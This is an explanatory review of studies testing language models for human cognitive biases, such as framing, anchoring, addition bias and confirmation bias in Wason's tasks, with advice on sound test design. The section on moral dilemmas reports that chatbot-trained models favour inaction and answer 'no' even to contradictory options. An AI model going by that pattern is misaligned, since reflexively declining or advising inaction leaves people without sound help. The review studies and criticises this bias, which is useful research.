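*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) put 16 classic questions to twelve models, 100 times each. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and date from 2022 to 2024. Newer ones have since replaced them. The study recruited no new participants and counted an answer as human-like if it was irrational and matched the most common human answer in earlier experiments. This label captures the direction of a bias, but not its size or the spread of people's answers.

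Six of the questions test preferences and ten test beliefs. The standard for beliefs is Bayes' rule, and the standard for preferences is expected utility theory, which values an option by averaging the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

In one preference question, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a certain gain of $500 and a coin flip that wins $1,000 or nothing. In a second scenario, it receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a coin flip that loses $1,000 or nothing. Both scenarios offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000, so the two answers should match. Most people take the certain option in the first scenario and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, even though both scenarios were in the same prompt.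 Llama 3 70B chose the certain option both times in every run.

Overall, more advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

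The evidence is stronger for beliefs than for preferences. On the preference questions, larger models were not significantly more human-like than smaller ones, though newer models were more human-like than older ones. The comparison by size is also questionable, because Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4 but don't give its size, and they list it as scoring slightly higher than GPT-4 on a test of general knowledge.

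Chen, Kirshner and colleagues found a similar split in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (2025), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases. The models matched the typical human bias in almost half of the experiments. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on problems with a clear mathematical answer but showed more bias on questions of preference. The stronger loss aversion that Keshavarz and colleagues found in newer models fits this pattern.

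Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power help models answer statistical questions correctly. They did not test either idea. Several of the belief questions are textbook puzzles, so models may also do well on these questions because they have already seen the answers.

A forecasting task avoids this problem by using new random data. Each series follows the rule:

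xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here μ is a constant, which the team set to zero, ε is random noise, and ρ measures persistence. When ρ is 0, the last value doesn't help predict the next one, and when ρ is 1, each value is the last one plus noise. Since μ is zero, the best forecast of the next value is ρ times the last one. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made the same mistake, while GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast as if ρ were close to its true value.

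But the three models that forecast better also overestimated persistence when they had to predict five steps ahead. People do this too, and their overestimate is larger at five steps than at one. The models' short-term forecasts got worse when the prompt described the type of process in more detail, whereas the same information made no difference to people in the original experiment. A model can therefore resemble people in one condition and not in another.

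The team also tried to reduce the biases. Telling the model in one sentence to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers, averaged over the twelve models, by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs, though the second gain was only weakly significant. For three of the preference questions, the team tested two additions to this sentence. A step-by-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no improvement. A summary of common human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. Bini and colleagues attribute this drop to information overload, but the summary may also have prompted the errors it warned against.

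### Inaction and "no" in moral dilemmas

Omission bias is a preference for harm from doing nothing over harm from acting. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared this bias in people and models. In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen set the benefits of an action against a moral rule, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group.

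According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. This matters because a model that simply followed rules would also favour inaction if acting broke a rule and not acting didn't.

People and models differed even more clearly on questions about helping others, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25 percent of the time when it meant doing nothing. Averaging the two versions would make the models look more altruistic than people and hide that the difference came from their preference for doing nothing.

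The bias towards answering "no" also appeared in the second and third studies, which had 474 and 491 new participants. Suppose a roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model that prefers inaction should say "no" when asked whether to leave the call and "yes" when asked whether to stay on it, so a model that says "no" to both contradicts itself. 404 Media reports that in everyday dilemmas adapted from the online forum Reddit, the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

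The "no" bias is a more convincing fault than the strong preference for inaction, which some people could defend because they believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. No moral view supports advising someone both not to leave a call and not to stay on it.

### Adding and subtracting

People often try to improve things by adding to them and overlook what they could remove. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) tested this addition bias in 588 people and 680 outputs from GPT-4, then in 751 people and 1,080 outputs from GPT-4o.

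One task was to make a pattern in a 4-by-4 grid symmetrical by filling or emptying as few squares as possible. The other was to edit a summary of a news article, with certain word counts forbidden. In some versions, adding and subtracting took equal effort. In others, subtracting was easier. For example, the editor could reach an allowed length by cutting 6 words or adding 18.

People and models both added more often than they subtracted. In the first study, 57 percent of people's solutions and 71 percent of GPT-4's were additive. In the second, the figures were 54 percent for people and 96 percent for GPT-4o. The table shows how often each group added when the effort changed.

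| Task and study | Group | Equal effort | Subtracting easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, first study | People | 65.7% | 29.2% |
| | GPT-4 | 54.1% | 69.4% |
| Summary, first study | People | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| | GPT-4 | 77.6% | 90.6% |
| Grid, second study | People | 69.1% | 40.3% |
| | GPT-4o | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Summary, second study | People | 62.5% | 49.6% |
| | GPT-4o | 98.9% | 94.1% |

People added less when subtracting was easier, but GPT-4 added more. GPT-4o, like people, added slightly less on the summary task, but showed no significant change on the grid task.

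GPT-4 solved fewer than 4 percent of the grids correctly, compared with at least 80 percent for people, so its choices there may reflect confusion more than a preference. Confusion is a less likely explanation for GPT-4o, which was correct more than 60 percent of the time when it drew its answer as a grid. Of these correct solutions, 95 percent were additive, compared with 47 percent of people's. The human data are also limited, because the second grid experiment kept only 309 of its 772 participants after exclusions.

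### The selection task in three languages

Models do not always make the same errors as people. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) gave 169 people a version of Wason's selection task in English, Hebrew or Russian. They ran the same task the same number of times on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in August 2025.

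Their version replaces the cards with airline passengers. Anyone flying out of the United States must show a passport. One passenger is going to London, one is going to Boston, one shows a passport and one shows an identity card. The check-in agent should check the London passenger's document and ask where the passenger with the identity card is going, since only these two could be breaking the rule. Asking where the passport holder is going can find a case that fits the rule but can't reveal a violation. Wason saw this kind of choice as confirmation bias. The agent picks from a fixed list of checks, whereas in the 2-4-6 task people or models must come up with their own.

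People solved the task 19 percent of the time in English, 29 percent in Hebrew and 49 percent in Russian. Claude and Gemini were right at least 93 percent of the time in every language. GPT-4o was right in 84 percent of English runs and 88 percent of Hebrew runs, but only 45 percent of Russian runs. Its Russian results were the only ones from the models that resembled human confirmation bias.

Even that sign of confirmation bias in GPT-4o is uncertain, because Grander and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, and the model's mistakes may not have been the ones that the bias predicts. The prompt told the models, but not the people, to ignore any knowledge of well-known puzzles. The participants also chose their own language, so the three human groups may have differed in other ways too.

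The same models did worse on a question about word frequency. When asked whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word, GPT-4o answered correctly in 2 of 58 English runs, compared with 16 of 58 people.

### Having a bias and predicting one

A psychologist can predict that most people will fall for a framing effect without falling for it herself. A language model might be able to do the same. Asking it what a person will do therefore tests its knowledge of people, and a test of its advice has to ask what the person should do instead.

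Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, studied the second ability. A chatbot gave 1,648 people six choice problems, three on framing and three on status quo bias. Some people first answered easy questions, such as what music they liked. Others compared a series of imaginary artists, each described by reference to earlier ones, and had to remember the details. People showed both biases, and the harder conversation strengthened them in some cases.

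The researchers then gave models each person's demographic details and earlier conversation and asked them to predict that person's choice. Accuracy varied between problems, but the predictions reproduced both the biases and the effect of the harder conversation. Models from the GPT-4 family predicted people's choices better than GPT-5 did, but this doesn't mean that they are more biased than GPT-5 when they make their own decisions.

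Some bias studies mix a model's ability to imitate people's decisions with its ability to make good judgements itself. Cheung and colleagues asked models either to emulate people's decisions or to advise on them, and only the advice directly tests the model's own judgement. In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Wang and Redelmeier had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro play various clinicians and make medical recommendations in tests of ten biases. The models recommended surgery for lung cancer 75 percent of the time when they read survival rates, and 12 percent when they read the equivalent death rates. The biases were generally larger than those in earlier studies of real clinicians, although the models correctly allowed for false positives in a screening test. Because the models were playing clinicians, part of the effect could be an exaggerated imitation of how clinicians think.

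### How much the answers vary

Different people's answers to a question vary more than one model's repeated answers. For the four main models in Bini and colleagues' experiments, all 100 answers fell into the same category in 52 of the 64 combinations of model and question. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, by contrast, 28 percent of people rejected the popular option when the wording stressed lives saved.

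The settings explain part of this uniformity. Bini and colleagues used a fairly low temperature, which makes a model's choice of each token less random. But GPT-4o gave additive solutions 96 percent of the time in Uhler and colleagues' second study, which used a higher temperature. Models' answers are also not always uniform. GPT-4's answers split 51 to 49 on a question about overconfidence.

Running a model 100 times is more like asking one person the same question 100 times than like asking 100 people. The model's answers vary less, which can make it look more extreme than people. If 60 percent of people make an error and a model makes it every time, the model matches the typical person but doesn't reproduce the variation among people.

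Small changes of wording can still shift a model's answers sharply. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as minor as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". That result alone doesn't show that people are less sensitive to wording, but the "no" bias in Cheung and colleagues' experiments supports that view, as does one of Uhler and colleagues' results. Asking GPT-4 to "improve" a summary instead of "edit" it raised its share of additive solutions from 76 to 96 percent. In people, the share rose from 65 to 73 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

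In the same experiments, however, people responded much more consistently than models to the effort each solution required, which was the detail that should have mattered. Models are therefore not simply more sensitive than people.

### From similar answers to similar causes

The addition results show why a shared bias is weak evidence of a shared cause. If GPT-4 and people added for the same reason, making subtraction easier should have moved both in the same direction. Uhler and colleagues suggest that people tend to add by habit but take effort into account, while GPT-4 mostly follows patterns in language, where words for adding are more common than words for subtracting. GPT-4's accuracy was poor, so another possibility is that it often failed to work out which solution was easier.

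Two models with the same bias may have it for different reasons. A model that answers "yes" or "no" selects a verdict, a word and a position in the list of options all at once. Haonan Huang (2026) separated these in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* by asking ten recent models whether they approved or opposed an action, reversing the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

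Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without extended reasoning, had the largest apparent bias towards "no", scoring −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the last option accounted for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for rejecting what the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the ordinary test, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it scored 0.42, leaning towards affirming whatever the question proposed. The ordinary test was therefore misleading about what influenced each model's answers.

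Omission bias may also have different origins in people and models. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one with pretraining only, one further trained as a chatbot, and one called Centaur, trained on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot version showed strong omission and "no" biases. If these biases came only from human writing, the pretrained version should have shown them too. The result therefore suggests that they came from chatbot training. However, the pretrained version has had less training in answering questions, so erratic answers could have hidden an existing bias.

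## How to tell a real bias from a flaw in the test

A flawed test can make an unbiased model look biased, or hide a real bias. In the yes-no experiments above, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed strongly inclined to reject moral proposals, but most of that came from a preference for the word "no". Researchers can guard against most flaws when they design a test, but correcting for them afterwards is much harder.

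### Problems the model already knows

A test is contaminated when it, or writing about it, appears in a model's training data. Textbooks often describe the disease problem and the wheel of fortune experiment, usually with people's answers and an explanation of the error. A model will look biased if it repeats the human answer and rational if it repeats the explanation, whatever it would do with an unfamiliar problem.

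In *Machine Psychology* (2024), Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues criticise many studies for reusing published prompts unchanged. They also note that several human-like biases had largely disappeared from the then-newest models, either because the models reasoned better or because the problems had leaked into their training data. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the usual errors on classic tests, and suggests that they may recognise the problems. A good score on a famous problem is therefore weak evidence that a model would avoid the same error on other problems.

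In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for contamination from four questionnaires about personality and values. When they hid the key word of a question, the models supplied it 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 79 percent. The models were also good at choosing answers to reach a target score. On a five-point scale, they missed it by 0.45 points on average, while random answers would miss by about 1.7. The evidence that models had memorized questions word for word was weaker. When the team asked for a question by its number, the average model's attempt was no closer to the original than a short definition of the trait would have been.

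These results apply to bias tests only by analogy. Han and colleagues didn't test any bias problems, and a personality questionnaire has no correct answer that a model could have memorised. The prompt also told the models to aim for a target score, so the results don't show that models adjust their answers unasked. But if models have learned this much about published questionnaires, researchers can't assume that a famous bias problem is absent from the training data.

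Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested more directly whether a model's familiarity with an experiment changes the result. Bose ran classic experiments with and without a sentence naming the experiment, using both textbook and invented content. In the framing tests, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, nearly always chose the certain option under either wording when the sentence was absent. With the sentence, the model made the human error in the disease problem, choosing the certain option 99.4 percent of the time when the wording stressed lives saved but 37.5 percent of the time when it stressed deaths.

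The gap was 62 percentage points with the textbook content and 79 with the invented content, so the model wasn't just repeating the published result. It may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show. The difference between 62 and 79 is tentative because there was only one scenario of each kind. The lack of a framing effect without the sentence is also limited evidence against a bias, because a model that almost always takes the certain option has little room to show a framing effect.

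The usual remedy is to keep the structure of a problem but change its wording, characters, numbers and order. Running the famous version as well gives a rough measure of contamination. Bose did this with Asch's conformity experiment, in which everyone else in the group gives the same wrong answer about the length of a line. In runs that named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group 46 percent of the time. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of symbols, it followed the group 4 percent of the time. Some researchers set their tests in invented worlds, because a model can still use memorised facts when the wording is new.

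### Wording, order and labels

Models can be very sensitive to the form of a prompt. Lin (2027) reviews psychological research on language models in *From Prompts to Constructs* and cites experiments in which trivial changes, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Hagendorff and colleagues write that models also tend to rely more on information near the end of a prompt and to favour words common in their training data.

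A paired-prompt test removes some of these effects. If a model slightly prefers option A, and the certain option is A in both versions, the preference raises the rate of certain choices in both and roughly cancels out when the tester subtracts one rate from the other. It doesn't cancel out in a test that counts biased answers. A strong preference can hide a framing effect even in a paired test, because a model that always picks A gives the same answer to both versions. Reversing the options in half of the prompts at least reveals such a preference.

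The control also has to match the treatment in everything except the detail under test. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, unrelated stories before easy moral choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories, for example about a foul smell, lowered the probability of the moral choice by up to 30 percentage points compared with no story, but by at most 9 points compared with a neutral story. In Llama 3.2 3B, the model with the largest drop, most of the effect therefore came from adding any story at all.

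A neutral control can also increase the measured effect. In another of their tests, unpleasant stories made Gemma 3 4B more likely to call someone's behaviour wrong, by 48 points compared with no story and 53 points compared with a neutral one.

A control is harder to match to the treatment when the treatment has several parts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models that grade answers, and seven gave lower grades when the prompt included information about an earlier score. The researchers suspected that the wording about revising a grade caused part of the drop, so they also tested that wording without the earlier score. Grades were generally lower still with the full prompt. But the two prompts differed in more than the score, so the extra drop can't be attributed to anchoring alone.

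A researcher who tries enough versions of a test can find almost any result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports an anchoring experiment run in 2,430 versions, which varied the model family, system prompt, question, distance of the anchor and treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, and researchers rarely report the ones they tried and dropped. Vaccaro recommends preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

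### When the extra detail carries information

The anchors in the marketing scenarios above could have been reasonable hints, and so could a default that an expert chose. An AI system that shifts its answer towards such a hint isn't necessarily making an error.

Bayes' rule shows how far an estimate should move. Suppose a model's own estimate has a typical error of σ, and the anchor is a hint with a typical error of τ. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is:

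best estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × anchor, where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

If the model can answer accurately without the hint, σ is close to 0, so w is too, and the model should ignore the hint. If it has almost no information about the answer, σ is very large and w is close to 1, so it should more or less repeat the hint. A random number carries no information about the answer, which is like an infinite τ, so w is 0 however little information the model has.

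Bose's anchoring results roughly fit this formula. The anchoring index is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if estimates move as far as the anchors do. For gpt-oss-120B, it was 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on invented quantities, compared with about 0.49 in people. Bose accepts that repeating the only number in the prompt may be rational. Questions that the model can partly answer would be a better test. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong and follow them when they are unsure but right, so the questions would need to vary in both the model's confidence and its accuracy.

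Another solution is to tell the model where the number came from. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) attributes the same numbers to an unrelated random-number generator in one version and to a reliable reference source in another. Moving towards the random number is an error, while moving towards the reliable one is reasonable unless the model already knows the answer. Jhang also separates three things that tests of status quo bias often mix: calling an option the current one, filling it in beforehand, and implying that someone endorses it. Of these, only the endorsement is clearly a reason to choose the option.

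Models may also infer more from a detail than the tester intended. Lin's review describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model became more likely to buy a product as its price rose, at least at first. The model seemed to infer that other prices had risen too. Telling it about the experimental change produced a more plausible result, but Bose's findings show that this can create another problem, because a model may behave differently when it has information about the experiment.

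### Thousands of calls on five scenarios

A single answer to a prompt is hard to interpret. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave chatbots a well-known problem about the accuracy of a mammogram. ChatGPT-3.5 solved it in March 2023 and failed it in August, while Google's Bard did the reverse. With one answer each time, nobody can tell whether the models had changed or the answers differed by chance.

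Repeated calls solve that problem, but they can't replace new scenarios. Suppose a researcher tests anchoring in five scenarios, each with two versions, and runs each version 400 times, for a total of 4,000 calls. The anchor shifts the average answer by 14, 9, 2, −1 and −4 percentage points in the five scenarios, or 4 points overall. If single answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 15 points, treating every call as independent gives a standard error of 15 × √(2/2,000), or about 0.5 points. The overall shift is then more than eight times its standard error, so it looks certain.

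The five shifts have a standard deviation of 7.4 points. If the researcher wants to know about anchoring in general, the standard error is 7.4/√5, or 3.3 points. The 95 percent confidence interval then runs from about −5 to 13, so the data are consistent with no general effect. The smaller standard error is correct only for a claim about these five scenarios.

More generally, with J scenarios and m calls per version of each:

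standard error = √((B² + 2W²/m) / J)

Here B is the standard deviation of the true shifts across scenarios, and W is the standard deviation of answers to the same prompt. More calls per scenario shrink only the term with W, while more scenarios shrink both terms. In the example, ten times as many calls would barely change the standard error of 3.3. Spreading the same 4,000 calls over 50 scenarios would reduce it to about 1.1.

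*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* asked five models to set the launch price of a smartwatch, 20 times with a low anchor and 20 times with a high one. The result for GPT-4o was statistically significant, but it shows only that GPT-4o anchored when pricing this smartwatch. Even hundreds of scenarios may not be enough to show a general bias if they share the same wording. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, the 1,000 tests of each bias come from 200 scenarios but only one pair of templates. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) calls generalising from one wording to all wordings a fixed-effect fallacy.

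The standard solution is to group related answers in the analysis. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to calculate clustered standard errors, which treat a group of answers as a single observation if they always rise and fall together. When people take the test too, the analysis must also account for each person giving several answers. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) does this with a statistical model that estimates separate effects for each participant and each template.

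### From short scenarios to real tasks

Even a sound result from a short scenario may not predict what a model does in a real task. Lin's review describes a model that scored low on extraversion in a questionnaire but gave very extraverted answers in open-ended situations. The mismatch may be smaller for bias tests, since most ask for a choice instead of a self-description, but a real task also contains far more information. When Shaw and colleagues used long Reddit posts, irrelevant stories still shifted the models' verdicts, by up to 28 percentage points on average, but the direction of the shift mostly varied from model to model.

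Researchers can check whether a short test predicts behaviour by putting the same manipulation into a realistic task and seeing whether the models with the highest bias scores are also the most affected there. This check matters most for agents that search or work for a long time. It is less important when someone asks a chatbot one question or a model grades answers, because the test already closely resembles those uses. Anchoring in a model that grades answers would be a practical fault even if it had nothing in common with anchoring in people.

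### What a careful test can establish

Paired-prompt tests can still be useful despite these problems. New or generated scenarios make it unlikely that a model is repeating a memorised answer, and testing many paraphrases shows whether a result depends on one wording. Adding swapped options and matched controls makes most of the alternative explanations above much less likely.

Good tests can also find that a bias is missing. Bose looked for the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. In people, mentioning the past spending raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. In gpt-oss-120B, it changed the share by less than 2 points in all 12 conditions. However, the prompts stated that stopping was more cost-effective, which made the right choice fairly easy.

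Anchoring in models could still be real even though Vaccaro's results vary widely, because the effect may depend on the model, the question and the size of the anchor. Researchers need to report every version of a test, rather than just one, to learn where the effect occurs.

### One anchoring question, from first draft to reported result

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether random numbers influence a model's estimates, and she starts with the famous question about African countries in the United Nations. The model has probably seen this question, which is also ambiguous. Talboy and Fuller took the correct answer to be 100 percent, because all African countries are members. They marked Bard wrong for answering 28 percent, the share of UN members that are African, though Tversky and Kahneman almost certainly meant that share.

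She writes a new question instead: "A town library has 12,000 members and lends books for three weeks. How many books come back late in a typical month?" The model knows something about libraries but can't have memorised the answer. It usually estimates 600, so she multiplies and divides this by 1.5 to get anchors of 900 and 400. Jhang set anchors the same way, but started from the true answers to factual questions.

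The two main prompts are identical except for the number, which both describe as the output of a random-number generator unconnected with the library. The model answers whether the real figure is higher or lower than this number, then estimates the figure. Another pair of prompts attributes the same numbers to a reliable report on similar libraries.

The library case is only one item, so she writes 60 cases on different subjects, each in four wordings. She uses "higher or lower" in half of the wordings and "lower or higher" in the other half. She uses ten cases for a pilot and leaves them out of the results. She runs the United Nations question to check for contamination, but doesn't include it in the score.

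Before running the other 50 cases, she publishes her plan. It follows Vaccaro's template and lists the exact model version, settings, full prompts, drafts she tried and main analysis. It also explains how she will handle refusals. Bose's program at first logged refusals as formatting errors because it didn't recognise the model's curly apostrophes. This mistake hid the main finding of one experiment. She also states the smallest effect that would matter, an index of 0.1. Jhang set such thresholds too, and of 45 preregistered tests, 11 confirmed the predicted direction, but only one effect exceeded its threshold.

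She runs each prompt five times, in random order and each time in a new conversation. With 50 cases, four conditions and four wordings, that makes 4,000 calls. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends saving the raw answers and recording the date, because companies sometimes update models without notice. Lin warns that answers can vary even at a temperature of 0, so repeats would be necessary at any setting.

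For each case, she takes the median of the 20 answers in each condition and calculates the index that Jhang uses:

index = ln(estimate with high anchor / estimate with low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

The logarithms make a rise from 400 to 600 count as much as a rise from 600 to 900. In the library case, the median estimates are 660 and 560 with the random numbers, so the index is ln(660/560) / ln(900/400), or 0.20. With the report, they are 800 and 450, and the index is 0.71. The report affects the model's estimates much more than the random number does, as it should, but the random number still has some effect.

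Over the 50 cases, the index for random numbers averages 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error is 0.25/√50, or about 0.035, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.25, which is above her limit of 0.1. She reports that on 50 new estimation questions in December 2026, this version of the model moved its estimates about 18 percent as far as the random anchors moved, on a logarithmic scale. She also reports the results for each wording and for the reliable source, and the number of refusals. She would have to give the same 50 cases to people before saying that the model anchors as much as people do.

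## Rule-discovery games that test whether models try to disprove their guesses

Unlike most paired prompts, a rule-discovery game lets the model choose what to test, so it can show whether the model looks for evidence against its own view. The best known is the 2-4-6 task, which Peter Wason devised before his selection task. Researchers have adapted it for language models and for people working with a chatbot.

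### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down other triples of numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each triple fitted. They were to announce a rule only when highly confident. Anyone who announced a wrong rule could carry on, for up to 45 minutes.

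The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but most students started with a narrower idea. One tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and then 1-3-5. All four triples fitted the rule, so she announced that each number was two more than the last. But any triple that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so these tests could not have disproved her guess. She announced three more wrong rules before she tried 1-4-9 and found the right one.

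Only 6 of the 29 students gave the correct rule in their first announcement, though 21 eventually found it. Those six had tried an average of eight triples before announcing a rule, compared with fewer than four for the students whose first announcement was wrong.

### The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests

A test is compatible if the triple fits the player's current guess, and incompatible if it doesn't. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests measures how often the player looks beyond the guess. A low ratio means the player mostly tries examples that fit the guess. Wason found an average ratio of 1.79 among students who were right first time and 0.24 among those who were wrong.

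This invented game starts with 10, 20, 30 and has the same hidden rule, that the numbers must be in increasing order. The player's guess throughout is "goes up by 10".

| Test | Triple | Type | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 50, 60 | Compatible | Fits the hidden rule |
| 2 | 5, 15, 25 | Compatible | Fits the hidden rule |
| 3 | 30, 20, 10 | Incompatible | Doesn't fit |
| 4 | 1, 2, 10 | Incompatible | Fits the hidden rule |

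Test 3 is incompatible with the guess, but the answer is what the guess predicts, so the test doesn't disprove it. Test 4 disproves the guess because 1, 2, 10 fits the hidden rule without going up by 10. The player switches to "increasing order" and wins with a ratio of 2/2, or 1.

Suppose the player then loses another game after 40 compatible and 5 incompatible tests, a ratio of 0.125. The average of the two games' ratios is 0.56, but the ratio for their combined tests is 7/42, or 0.17. Wason averaged the students' individual ratios. The main study of language models combines the tests, which gives long, unsuccessful games most of the weight, so its ratios aren't directly comparable with his.

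### Eighty games for language models

The original puzzle is so well known that its answer may be in a model's training data. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 16 other rules, each with five starting triples, for a total of 80 games. Every starting triple fits four of the rules. For example, 97, 67, 37 starts four games, where the rules are that all the numbers are prime, that at least one is prime, that all are positive, and that no number is larger than the one before it.

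In each of 45 rounds, the model gives its current guess at the rule, proposes a triple, and receives feedback on whether the triple fits the rule, but not on whether the guess is right. A game counts as solved if any of the 45 guesses is correct, which is generous because a model could give the right rule once and then abandon it. Another language model graded the guesses, and its grades matched a human checker's on 198 of 200.

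The study tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. It ran three of them, all Qwen3 models, both with and without thinking (written reasoning before each answer), giving eleven sets of results. With the basic instructions, success ranged from 6 percent for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In all eleven sets, the models made more compatible tests than incompatible ones. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests was 0.66 for Gemini and 0.25 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved 11 percent of its games, always with its first guess, before it had tested anything, so its tests never led it from a wrong rule to the right one.

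### Thinking raised success but not the ratio

The Qwen3 models allow a direct comparison, since only the thinking setting changes.

| Model | Thinking | Games solved | Right at first guess | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 6% | 1% | 0.35 |
| | On | 21% | 9% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 23% | 18% | 0.72 |
| | On | 34% | 13% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 33% | 23% | 0.50 |
| | On | 41% | 15% | 0.14 |

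All three models solved more games with thinking on, yet their ratios fell by more than half. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge in their results that less confirmation bias doesn't explain the gains from thinking. But they write in their introduction that recent models with longer reasoning show less confirmation bias, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The average ratio across all the models was about 0.30 with thinking and 0.44 without. The claim fits Gemini best, but even Gemini's ratio was lower than Qwen3-14B's with thinking off.

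The study also found that a higher ratio went with more success within both thinking and non-thinking models. This is compatible with the Qwen3 results, because thinking may help a model draw better conclusions from its tests, whatever their type. Qwen3-32B recovered from a wrong first guess in 8 of the 80 games without thinking and in 21 with it.

The ratio may also overstate how often the models that don't think try to disprove their guesses. These models wrote only about 7 to 14 tokens per turn, so some of their incompatible tests could be failed attempts to propose a triple that fitted the guess. The ratio counts these mistakes the same as deliberate attempts to disprove the guess.

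### Two remedies from research on people

Jhaveri and colleagues then changed the instructions, using two methods that psychologists had developed for people. In Think-in-Opposites, the instructions are to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. Given 97, 67, 37, a model might pick the descending order and test 37, 67, 97. If that fits the rule too, the order probably doesn't matter. In Dual-Goal, the task is to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all other triples, called MED. The answer to each test is then "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no".

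The paper's headline result, that these instructions raised average success from 42 to 56 percent, covers only the six models that used thinking. Think-in-Opposites brought them to 55 percent and Dual-Goal to 57 percent, and both raised the ratio. In the five models without thinking, neither method changed the ratio significantly. Think-in-Opposites still raised their success by about 6 percentage points, but Dual-Goal lowered it by 6. Qwen3-32B did especially badly with Dual-Goal, falling from 33 to 10 percent. Keeping track of two rules may be too much for a model that answers without thinking first.

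Dual-Goal also had uneven effects on Gemini, the strongest model. With Dual-Goal, Gemini solved 14 of the 15 games about positive and negative numbers, up from 6, but 8 of the 15 games about odd and even numbers, down from 13.

It is less clear that the methods worked by making models try to disprove their guesses. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to test triples that contradict its current idea, so a higher ratio partly shows that the model followed instructions. The two measures also didn't always move together. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, improved from 50 to 59 percent with Think-in-Opposites, but its ratio only rose from 0.36 to 0.37.

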